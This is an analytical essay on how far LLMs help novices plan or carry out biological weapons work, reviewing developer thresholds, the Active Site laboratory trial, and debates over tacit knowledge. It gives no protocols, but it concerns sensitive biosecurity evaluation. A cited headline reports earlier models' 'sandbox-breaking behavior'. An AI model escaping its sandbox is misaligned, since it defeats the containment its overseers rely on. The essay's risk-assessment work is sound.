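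In May 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that includes filters against weapons-related requests and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic requires ASL-3 for models that can significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that Opus 4 met this description. It applied the protections provisionally and said it might return to the lower level if further testing showed they were unnecessary. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 at the lower level.

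In July 2025, a month before GPT-5, OpenAI took a similar precaution by treating ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out multi-step tasks, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, describes OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold as roughly equivalent. Both concern meaningful help to people with few resources and a moderate scientific education.

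So neither decision was a finding that the model could help a novice build a weapon, and only one followed a new acquisition trial. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven developers that July, lists a trial for Anthropic but none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. OpenAI's earlier trial had tested GPT-4, which was two generations behind.

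### CB-1, CB-2 and the newest models

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first, CB-1, concerns known weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, defines it as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain and deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. This is very close to the threshold behind ASL-3. The second, CB-2, concerns novel weapons and much more capable users.

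Anthropic has changed the wording of CB-2 and calls the change a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier description was based on helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources, while the newer one requires a model to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Replacing a world-leading specialist seems harder than helping a team that already has experts, so a model could meet the old description but not the new one.

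In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 the same way in July.

Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did not trigger CB-2 either. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but complains that Anthropic has not explained what result would have changed it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the same decision for the previous version relied heavily on exercises with human participants, many of them experts. Such exercises, including trials with participants who have doctorates, suit a threshold for replacing specialists, but they reveal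 little about whether a beginner can now write a sound plan.

The published evidence on beginners consists of a 2025 result for Opus 4 and, since then, only a series of classifications. A later Anthropic system card lists no acquisition trial among its biological tests, and its uplift trial is aimed at the next safety level. A company that already applies the protections CB-1 requires has little practical reason to keep testing whether a model needs them.

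Anthropic's statements about current models also vary in strength. It judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons. Its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public was more definite. *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the filing as stating that the company's most capable models have already demonstrated capabilities that could meaningfully assist people seeking such weapons. The statements concern different models, and a company selling shares has a legal incentive to list every risk in broad terms, so the filing is weak evidence that Anthropic knows of a result it has not published.

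### Epoch AI's criticism and the case for acting early

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological risk tests of eight developers in June 2025, shortly after the Opus 4 decision. They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that LLMs can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. One of their complaints is that, without the rubric, readers cannot know what a score of 25% or 63% represents. Some secrecy is justified, but Ho and Berg point out that developers also withhold details that would not help an attacker, such as the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg would trust tests by outside bodies more, because developers have a commercial reason to test or report too little.

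Ho and Berg found Anthropic's thresholds especially puzzling. Five times a control score of 25% is 125%, and Anthropic does not state whether scores can exceed 100%. Its alternative threshold is a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which they suggest may be the gain divided by the assisted score. If so, the two thresholds are identical, because after a fivefold increase, four-fifths of the final score is gain. If 100% is also the maximum, a perfect plan would have reached only four times the control score, a raw uplift of 0.75, so no result against this control group could have counted as significant additional risk.

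A more general weakness of ratios is that they depend on the control group's score. With an assisted score of 63%, a control score of 20% would have given a ratio of 3.15, above the acceptable limit, while a control score of 30% would have given 2.1, well below it. The model would have been equally useful in both cases. A threshold set on the assisted group's score, or on the number of plans without critical failures, would depend less on who was in the control group.

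Ho and Berg's other main objection is that text-based trials leave out the obstacles sceptics consider most important: hands-on skill and access to equipment and facilities. They are not fully persuaded by the sceptics, since some kinds of tacit knowledge can be written down and many people already have access to laboratories. They also accept that physical tests are too expensive to run for every model. They conclude that the evidence cannot settle the matter, so they consider Anthropic's decision to activate ASL-3 largely justified.

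That conclusion depends on whether one considers a missed danger or a false alarm the worse mistake. OpenAI made this point in 2024 when it warned against relying on statistical significance. Standard tests are designed to avoid false alarms, but for a warning system a missed danger may do far more harm. Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Tests take longer to interpret as a model approaches a threshold, and new protections need a period of use before they work well. A developer that waits for proof may have to build its safeguards after the dangerous model is in public use.

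Acting early also has drawbacks, some of which fall on legitimate users. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the principle behind its safeguards as "if-then": if a model exceeds a certain capability, then stricter protections follow. Anthropic applied those protections to Opus 4 without establishing that it had exceeded that capability. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, the widely available version of Mythos 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to the older Opus 5. Approved organisations can apply for the less restricted version.

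These drawbacks seem acceptable when the alternative could be contributing to a pandemic, even if that is unlikely. But a decision made as a precaution requires less evidence, so it should not be cited as evidence of the danger.

### What a better plan is worth

A score of 63% does not mean a 63% chance of success. Every plan contained critical failures, so possibly none of them would have worked as written. The ratio of 2.53 also doesn't carry over to the chance of success at the planning step. As an invented example, assume that a plan works only if it gets ten separate points right, and that a participant's score is the chance of getting each one right. About one plan in a million would be fully correct at 25% per point, and about one in a hundred at 63%. The relative uplift would then be around ten thousand, though 99 in 100 assisted plans would fail.

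A written plan is also fixed once submitted, whereas a real attacker who found that a step didn't work could take the problem back to the model and revise the plan. A plan with two serious errors needs less repair than one with six, so the reduction in critical failures is at least as informative as the average score. Unfortunately, Anthropic's essay describes that reduction only in words and a chart. Revising a plan only fixes the errors an attacker notices, however. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study were right less than half the time when they felt completely certain, so many would probably follow a mistaken plan for a long time before questioning it.

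Carrying out an acquisition plan also depends on suppliers agreeing to sell, and some check who is ordering synthetic DNA and what the order contains. Money, patience and the risk of attracting attention also matter, but a grader can only guess at them from a written plan. Anthropic calls text-based trials substantially weaker proxies for real situations, and lists access to materials and persistence among the things they miss.

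Even so, these trials indicate that finding documents is easier than turning them into a coherent plan. OpenAI's participants found a great deal of the information online, but Anthropic's control group, with the internet and up to two days, scored only 25%, and none of RAND's internet-only teams produced a satisfactory plan in seven weeks. This weakens the common argument that help with planning doesn't matter because the information is already available to anyone who looks. Unaided planning is far from certain to succeed, so a model could help, and in 2025 Opus 4 appears to have helped somewhat.

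## Novices in the laboratory

Sceptics see laboratory work as the main obstacle, even for someone with a sound plan. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues tested whether LLMs help beginners with this work. They report that earlier public studies in working laboratories were either short or pilots with ten people or fewer. Their eight-week trial had 153 participants and was the largest of its kind when they published it in February 2026.

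### The Active Site trial

The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 novices to use the internet and LLMs, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total. Before learning which group they were in, they all took safety training and a four-hour course on using LLMs.

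The five tasks represented the kinds of work involved in making a virus. The three "core" tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. A warm-up task tested accurate handling of small volumes of liquid, and an extra task was measuring a quantity of RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Hong and colleagues chose low-risk materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected so that their products could not be combined into anything dangerous.

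For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions. They had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try as often as they liked. Staff gave no technical help, and participants could read online forums but not post on them or message anyone. The LLM group could switch freely between models. These ran without safety classifiers, the filters developers use to catch dangerous conversations, so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than what a filtered product would allow.

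Participants knew which group they were in, but the people judging their work did not. Two coordinators with no part in the assessment collected samples marked only with codes and mixed the two groups' samples together. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began and their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. Blinding and registration would have made it hard for anyone to steer the result, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers that helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

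### Results by task

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four people in the LLM group achieved it, and five in the internet-only group.

| Outcome | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and LLMs (77 people) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All three core tasks** | **5 (6.6%)** | **4 (5.2%)** | **0.759** |
| Cell culture | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 0.059 |
| DNA assembly | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.752 |
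| Virus production | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 0.192 |
| Liquid handling | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 0.329 |
| RNA measurement | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 0.290 |

The P values give the chance of a result at least this favourable to LLMs if LLMs made no difference. None is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the one for cell culture is close.

The difference in cell culture success does reach significance among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In that group, 79.7% of those with LLMs succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). But this analysis uses nearly the same evidence as the first. The LLM group had 11 more successes than the other group in both, and the gap widens only because the second analysis drops 25 people, of whom just four had succeeded. The tests were also one-sided, meaning they could detect only a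 benefit. Two-sided tests would roughly double the P values and make even the stronger result borderline. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, on the ground that each task measures a distinct skill.

Other measures suggest that LLMs probably helped with cell culture, mostly by letting people succeed sooner. Participants with LLMs succeeded about six days earlier on average, if those who never succeeded are counted as taking the whole trial. Among those who succeeded, participants with LLMs typically needed three attempts, compared with four in the other group.

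The lead in virus production is less convincing. Participants could attempt it only after succeeding at cell culture, which more people in the LLM group had done. Among those who passed cell culture, about 26% of the LLM group and 21% of the internet-only group succeeded. The lead also depends on the threshold for success. Hong and colleagues lowered it after the trial ended, but before they knew who was in which group, because they had supplied too little material for the original threshold to be realistic. On an intermediate measure for the same task, the groups tied at ten people each.

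### The pooled estimate and partial progress

Because there were so few successes on most tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. The model accounts for differences in task difficulty and individual skill, and uses evidence from each task to inform the estimates for the others. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the outcomes they had registered in advance.

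For a typical task of this kind, LLM access multiplied the chance of success by an estimated 1.42. If 10 in 100 novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 14 would succeed with an LLM as well. Under the statistical model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the credible interval), which covers anything from a moderate reduction to well over a doubling. The probability that LLMs helped at all is 85.5%, which leaves about a one-in-seven chance that they made no difference or made success less likely.

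The 1.42 figure applies to one task, and multiplying it across several would be a mistake. The model's estimate for the three core tasks together is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, whereas three successive gains of 1.42 would nearly triple the chance of completing a three-task sequence. DNA assembly probably accounts for part of the difference, since it held back most participants and LLMs brought no visible gain there.

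Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the last step of DNA assembly. Active Site divides the work differently in its own summary and counts 16 of 17. Both counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the steps are far from independent. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead carries over into the later steps. Some of the early steps also required little laboratory skill. Participants passed one by reporting that they had started, and another by requesting materials, whether or not these were the right ones.

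A second model compares how far each person got instead of counting the steps separately. Under this model, the probability that LLM users were more likely to reach a later stage is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This is fairly consistent evidence that LLMs helped people begin and keep going. Eight weeks were too short to find out whether the extra progress would eventually have produced more completions.

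### Why the null result is weak evidence of no effect

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks. They expected 58.5% of the internet-only group to complete DNA assembly and 42% to complete virus production, but only 18.4% and 11.8% did. Only the cell culture result was close to their assumption, with 55.3% succeeding compared with an expected 53%.

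The main comparison therefore depends on the nine people who did both tasks. In the LLM group, 12 people assembled the DNA, 14 produced the virus, and four did both. In the internet-only group, 14 assembled the DNA, nine produced the virus, and five did both. A slightly different overlap between the people who succeeded at each task would have reversed the result, and Active Site acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have been enough to reverse it.

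The overlap also shows why average success rates should not be multiplied together. Multiplying the internet-only group's rates for the three core tasks gives 1.2%, or about one person, but five people completed all three. Some of the excess comes from the rule that cell culture had to come first, and some probably comes from a few participants who were good at all three tasks.

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Trials usually aim for 80% or 90%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people in the internet-only group succeeded, their trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3. The internet-only group's success rate was 6.6%, so an odds ratio of 2 means that about 12.4% of the LLM group would succeed. If LLMs had almost doubled novices' chances, a trial like this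 one would therefore have missed the effect nearly two times in three. With five successes in the internet-only group, the LLM group would have needed about 13 for the difference to be statistically significant.

On the main outcome, the LLM group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times the other group's.

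The trial is more informative in absolute terms. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet-only group to 6.9 points in favour of the LLM group. Under these conditions, LLMs probably enabled no more than about seven in a hundred novices to succeed who would otherwise have failed. This is fairly clear evidence that mid-2025 models did not make laboratory work easy for beginners. However, the trial cannot rule out that LLMs doubled novices' success rate, and a doubling would carry through to the overall chance of a successful attack.

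### What forecasters expected

A companion study asked subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) to predict the trial's results. On average, they expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the LLM group to complete the core tasks. In the LLM group, 27% would have been about 21 people, but four completed the tasks.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, published an account by a researcher who helped run the trial. He reports that the result surprised most of the experts and superforecasters, and that several lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat. They had good reason to, but mostly because novices in both groups did badly. Forecasters had expected LLMs to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, which the trial's interval rules out. They had also expected LLMs to multiply the rate by 2.25, which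 is within the interval. With a baseline as low as the trial found, a real 2.25-fold increase would have had only about an even chance of being statistically significant.

In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The estimated risk rises less than the uplift, presumably because novices' laboratory skill is only one of many factors. Forecasters' estimates of biological risk were much closer together after they had seen both the trial's results and each other's answers, so it isn't clear how much of the agreement came from the evidence and how much from moving towards the group.

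The trial also measured how unaided novices perform, which METR says had been a major point of disagreement. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, a task that Hong and colleagues describe as relying on skills people traditionally learn from a mentor. Fewer than one in five succeeded at DNA assembly, which involves more working out on paper. These results fit poorly with the simplest version of the wet-lab bottleneck, in which manual skill is the only obstacle. Some bottleneck does exist, though, since roughly 94% of unaided novices failed to complete the core tasks even with a laboratory provided.

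### What the design left out and what it made harder

No trial can reproduce an attacker's situation, and the differences can make novices look either more or less capable than they would be. The table compares the trial with a lone novice using the same models outside it. "Too high" means the trial probably overstates the figure. The judgements in the last column are less certain than those in the middle one, because a condition that helps or hinders both groups equally does not change the ratio between them.

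| Feature of the trial | Success rates | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and materials supplied | Too high | Probably too low |
| Tasks kept separate and partly simplified | Too high | Unclear |
| Harmless virus that is relatively simple to make | Too high | Unclear |
| No help from other people | About right for someone isolated, too low for others | Too high for people who have an expert to ask |
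| No study outside the sessions | Too low | Probably too low |
| Eight-week limit | Too low | Unclear |
| Safety classifiers switched off | Too high with LLMs | Too high for filtered products |
| AI summaries blocked in web searches | Too low without LLMs | Too high compared with ordinary searching |

The study's largest omission is the work of obtaining and setting up what participants needed, because they were given a laboratory. That work would have stopped some of those who succeeded. If models gave no help with these earlier steps, leaving them out would not change the relative uplift. But Anthropic's planning trial suggests that models do help people work out what they need, so the uplift across the whole process is probably larger than the uplift in the laboratory alone.

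Separating the tasks also made the work easier, because participants received good starting materials for a later task even if they had done poorly at an earlier one. In a continuous project, people have to work with what they made, and an unnoticed fault from the first week may ruin the work done in the fourth. A model could help find such faults, or it could introduce them by giving advice that doesn't fit what the user did earlier. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding from their results that participants could set up a laboratory or finish a whole project on their own.

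The trial's ban on outside help matches the circumstances of an isolated amateur well. An attacker who can ask an experienced friend needs a model less, so the trial probably overstates what the model adds for that attacker.

Participants also could not read or practise with LLMs at home. An attacker could do both every evening, and the extra study would raise the chance of success with or without an LLM. In Zhang and colleagues' written tasks, novices with only the internet hardly improved as a session went on, while those with LLMs usually improved. If the same holds for background reading, extra study would help LLM users more, and the trial would understate the uplift. This evidence is indirect because those sessions lasted hours and a laboratory project lasts weeks.

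The eight-week limit could have made the measured uplift smaller or larger than a longer trial would have found. LLM users were further along when the trial ended and might have finished more often if they had had more time. But the internet-only group might equally have caught up, especially if a model mainly helps people work faster. Someone who keeps trying for a year has about six times as long as the participants did, though Righetti estimates that few lone attackers would persist that long.

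People's skill at using the models matters too. Four hours of training gave participants a better start than many members of the public had in 2025, but it was little preparation for eight weeks of specialised work. METR notes that users may be slow to learn what a model can do, and that outside developers may need months to build useful tools on top of one. Hong and colleagues therefore advise against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. METR does not take a position on whether such trials overstate or understate real effects, and calls for future studies to examine the question.

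*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, identifies a different gap in the trial, which required the same untrained person to use the model and do the bench work. The commentary argues that the next important experiment would have a novice design the work with AI and trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The trial's results on novices' manual work would matter much less under that arrangement, but the other people or company involved might notice what the work was for.

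### The Los Alamos pilot and the UK institute's findings

Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, ran a much smaller study that appeared in December 2025. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day exercise with harmless bacteria. Five used only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1, a late-2024 model older than those in the Active Site trial.

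On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished the exercise, compared with one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in o1's favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A chemical test then found the intended product in samples from three people with o1 and two without. The drop in o1's advantage from two people to one after the second attempt resembles the Active Site result for cell culture, where LLMs had their clearest effect on speed, but ten participants are too few to establish that the effect is the same.

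The researchers also helped anyone who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to word another question to the model. This help probably raised success in both groups and narrowed the gap between them. Because of it, the pilot is also weak evidence of how people would do alone. The researchers judged the exercise too easy to show much uplift, because most people could complete it without AI.

The researchers learned more from watching participants. Early sessions used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none, and users found its interruptions distracting and mostly went back to reading text. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the equipment problem, but some participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. The researchers conclude that studies like theirs should give up on statistical significance and describe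 in detail where models help or mislead people. Such detail is valuable, and the Active Site trial would be harder to interpret without its record of intermediate steps. But a risk estimate depends on whether people succeed more often with a model than without one, which observation alone cannot establish. A large trial can compare success rates and also record where models help or mislead people.

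The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) sounds more confident. The institute, a government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, reports from its internal studies that novices with access to an LLM can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The report gives no success rates, participant numbers or comparison-group results for these studies.

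Because there was no comparison group, the first finding is compatible with no uplift. In the Active Site trial, four novices with LLMs completed the core tasks, which shows that novices with LLMs can succeed at hard laboratory work, but five novices without LLMs also completed them. The second finding could mean that heavy use of a model leads to success, or that persistent people both ask more questions and succeed more often. In the Active Site trial, heavier users were somewhat more likely to succeed at cell culture, but the relationship was weak and could be due to chance. The estimate was imprecise, so the two studies do not necessarily conflict.

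The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts who used leading models to write a laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions) had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one compared with people using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute checked its scoring by carrying out some protocols in a real laboratory, but this shows only that the instructions can work, not that the people who wrote them could have followed them. The odds ratio is close to the 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues found across their written tasks. Two separate groups have measured a large gain for novices on written tasks, but the only sizeable trial of novices doing laboratory work found at best a much smaller gain.

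### Repeating the trial

The Active Site result describes the models and users of mid-2025, and such results soon go out of date. According to METR, developers launched four leading models while the trial was running, and a team of four had spent more than a year preparing it. The trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $0.4 million for SecureBio's virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. METR proposes a new trial about every six months to check whether the faster written tests are still reasonably accurate, and considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Active Site has committed to repeating and refining its method.

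A repeat of the same size would have the same weakness. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, a trial needs roughly 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling, more than four times as many as Active Site had. Organisers could also give participants longer, or choose a main outcome that about half of them reach, as they did with cell culture. Either change would make a difference easier to detect, but a shorter or simpler outcome would be weaker evidence of whether a novice could complete the whole sequence.

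## Why the novices failed in the laboratory

About 94% of the novices in Active Site's trial failed to complete the core tasks, with or without LLMs. They may have lacked manual and visual skills that written answers can't teach, the models' advice may have been wrong, or both. Better advice from stronger models would change little if the novices lacked the skill to carry it out. If bad advice was the obstacle, however, more novices should succeed as the advice improves, and the trial would be a poor guide to later models.

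In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera thinks the trial supports the hand-skill explanation. Olvera argues that AI helps substantially with preparation, but most later steps are manual and depend on years of practice. Olvera adds that when many uncertain steps must all succeed, help with a few of them leaves an unskilled person almost certain to fail. But advice can go wrong at any step, so better advice could help at many of them. It therefore matters how many of the trial's failures began with bad advice.

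### Wrong choices in the DNA assembly task

Hong and colleagues had already seen signs of bad advice in participants' conversations with the models. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but frequently recommended the wrong materials for DNA assembly. Participants with LLMs submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet-only group did, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

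Finding these errors requires reading a great many conversations, which METR listed among the unsolved practical problems of such trials. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, attempted this for one part of the DNA assembly task in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They examined two choices that participants had to make before any bench work. Participants had to pick the right components from a set that included wrong ones, then a method that would work with those components. Both choices can be made entirely at a computer.

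The trial's original coding counted a request for materials as correct if it contained the right components, even among several others. By that measure, 56 of the 60 people in the LLM group who requested materials requested the right ones. Only 12 people went on to succeed, so nearly all the failures seemed to have happened during the laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues later used the participants' laboratory notebooks to record what each person had used in their last attempt.

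| Stage reached | People in the LLM group | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Entered the trial | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right components | 33 | 27 |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 17 |

Of the 65 people who did not succeed, 31 made a wrong choice unrelated to manual skill. Another 17 had the right components and method but still failed. The remaining 17 never requested materials. Some of these may have stopped coming, since 25 people across the whole trial left early or missed too many sessions.

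These counts make the bench work look less difficult. Under the original coding, 12 of the 56 people who seemed ready to succeed did so, or 21%. With the notebooks taken into account, only 29 people had an approach that could have worked, so the success rate was 12 of 29, or 41%.

### Why 41% is probably too high

Rodriguez and colleagues say that the success rate at the bench "could be as high as" 41%, but they acknowledge that nobody can know whether the people who chose wrongly would have failed anyway. There is good reason to suspect that many would have, because someone who compares the options carefully and notices a bad recommendation is probably also more careful with samples and equipment. The 29 who chose correctly were therefore likely to be better at bench work than the 31 who did not.

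Using only the last attempt may also inflate the figure. A participant might have chosen the right components, made a mistake at the bench, wrongly blamed the components and switched to others. The new coding would count this person as having chosen wrongly, although the original problem was technique. People who succeeded had no reason to switch, so such miscoding removes only failures from the 29. The figure could also be too low, because someone who found the right combination only in the final week had little time to make it work. The five counts do not show how common each case was, though the notebooks might.

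The success rate is also uncertain because the sample was only 29 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%, before accounting for any differences between the two groups.

The 17 people who failed after choosing correctly did not necessarily all lack hand skill, either. The recoding covers only the components and the method, so a model could still have given them bad instructions for a later step. Some of the 31 wrong choices may have had little to do with the models, because participants could ignore good advice, misread it or follow a web page instead. The counts show where people's work went wrong, but determining whether a model led them there requires reading the conversations.

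A rough calculation indicates how much the wrong choices could have mattered. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the LLM group would have completed the task, or 32%. The internet-only group's rate was 18%, so the relative uplift would have been about 1.75. If the 31 who chose wrongly would have succeeded only half as often as the others even after choosing correctly, the LLM group's rate would have been 24% and the uplift about 1.3. In the trial, the LLM group did slightly worse than the internet-only group at this task. Better advice could plausibly have turned that deficit into a modest or fairly large advantage, but most participants would still have failed.

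The wrong choices help explain the LLM group's low success rate, but they can explain why the two groups did about equally well only if the internet-only participants chose about as well by searching as the LLM group did. The similar rates of correct requests suggest this, but they come from the same lenient coding that counted 56 people as ready when only 29 were. Comparing the components each group actually used would be more convincing.

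Extending these findings to the rest of the trial would also be risky. Rodriguez and colleagues chose this part of the work because it was essential to success, easy to verify and suited to a model's abilities. It is therefore a good place to look for bad advice, but it does not represent laboratory work in general well. Participants found virus production about as difficult as DNA assembly, and the recoding does not show how many of the failures in virus production began with a wrong choice.

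### Better advice from the 2026 models

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made, and that the newer models better handle prompts that are vague or leave out necessary information. They conclude that a future trial could show greater uplift.

The improvement with poor prompts may matter more than the corrected mistakes, because novices often don't know which details to mention. If a model can detect missing details or prompt the user for them, novices could get more of the information it holds without becoming more skilful.

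However, Rodriguez and colleagues compared only what the models recommended, and no novices tried the newer recommendations in a laboratory. Even in the favourable reading of the 2025 trial, more than half of the people with a workable approach did not finish. Correct answers also help only those who follow them, and participants who have already received several wrong answers may not trust the next one.

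The comparison also favours the new models, because researchers who begin with the old models' known mistakes can find that the new models have corrected them, but will not find mistakes that only the new models make. The choice of components also has a definite right answer that a model can work out from the information supplied. Many laboratory decisions are less clear-cut, such as whether to repeat a failed experiment or abandon it, and agents built on current models did worst on this kind of decision in the LabBench test. A model that no longer makes the errors of 2025 can therefore still be an unreliable guide to a project lasting several weeks.

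If AI capabilities had plateaued at their mid-2025 level rather than their late-2026 level, the mistakes since corrected would have remained, and users could have avoided them only by learning to check the answers.

### The history behind the hand-skill explanation

The idea that written instructions are not enough is much older than LLMs. One of its main proponents is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University who wrote *Barriers to Bioweapons* and whose research included an oral history of the American and Soviet weapons programmes. In an interview with Hear This Idea, she argues that analysts wrongly treated biological weapons like nuclear ones. They asked whether a group could get the technology, found that much of it has civilian uses and is on sale, and concluded that the weapons must be easy to make. Kathleen Vogel, who sat on Active Site's advisory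 board, has likewise long argued that threat assessments neglect the practical and social side of laboratory work.

The best-known example comes from the Soviet programme. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes two weapons that scientists at a Russian institute designed and other facilities then had to produce. The receiving staff had extensive written protocols and samples but could not make either weapon until people from the original team came to help. One plant, in Kazakhstan, took five years to achieve production. The visitors filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge, but adapting the process to the plant's equipment, people and local conditions took a further three years of experiments. The final product differed from the original design.

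Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that useful knowledge is held partly by individuals and partly by teams. Individuals may not realise that one of their habits is essential to the result. A team's knowledge largely disappears when the team breaks up, because no member has all of it. The way an organisation works can also help people learn or prevent them from learning. On this view, a novice needs far more than manual skill, and talking to a model cannot replace years of working alongside others.

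Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that organisation matters in covert groups too. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, tried to use biological weapons in the early 1990s. It had plenty of money and members with scientific training, but its biological attacks caused no known deaths. Its most notorious attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, used a chemical weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites Aum, the Soviet Union and Iraq as evidence that even the threat of an inspection or police activity can disrupt a programme. People may stop work, move equipment and destroy documents or material, and each time they lose some of what they have learned. Participants in the 2025 trial could work openly for eight weeks without these disruptions.

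Similar difficulties arise outside weapons work and biology. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) describes a long dispute in physics over measurements of sapphire. A group in Moscow reported remarkably precise results, and some distrusted the work when experienced laboratories in the United States and Britain could not reproduce it. If specialists can fail to repeat what other specialists have described, a beginner is unlikely to manage everything from a text. But the editorial leaves open how important it is to pass on knowledge by direct contact.

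Historical cases are strong evidence that documents and samples can be insufficient even for trained staff, but weaker evidence about what an interactive adviser could do. The Soviet visitors could demonstrate techniques, answer questions, notice mistakes and suggest changes. A model can do some of the answering and suggesting, and it is unclear from the history which part of the visitors' help was decisive. The Soviet plants were also attempting large-scale production, which requires more coordination than one person's work at a bench. Aum's failure is similarly hard to interpret because secrecy, poor decisions and poor technique are all possible explanations.

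Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that users without basic knowledge and skill cannot tell whether a model's guidance is right, and that even perfect instructions would not give them manual skill or the ability to adapt a method to local conditions. The DNA assembly results fit her first point well, since many participants took the wrong components to the bench. But that problem becomes less serious as models make fewer mistakes. Her second point would hold even if models made no mistakes, so it bears more directly on whether the barrier will last.

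### The argument that the barrier is overstated

*The myth of the tacit knowledge barrier*, a SecureBio and RAND essay by Rodriguez and colleagues, takes the opposite side. SecureBio had already argued from its work on the virology test that models can now handle troubleshooting that virologists expect people to need experienced help with. Despite its title, the essay accepts that practical know-how matters a great deal and that written protocols alone are unlikely to make a novice an expert, but it argues that repeated feedback from a model could make some novices "good enough" to pose a threat.

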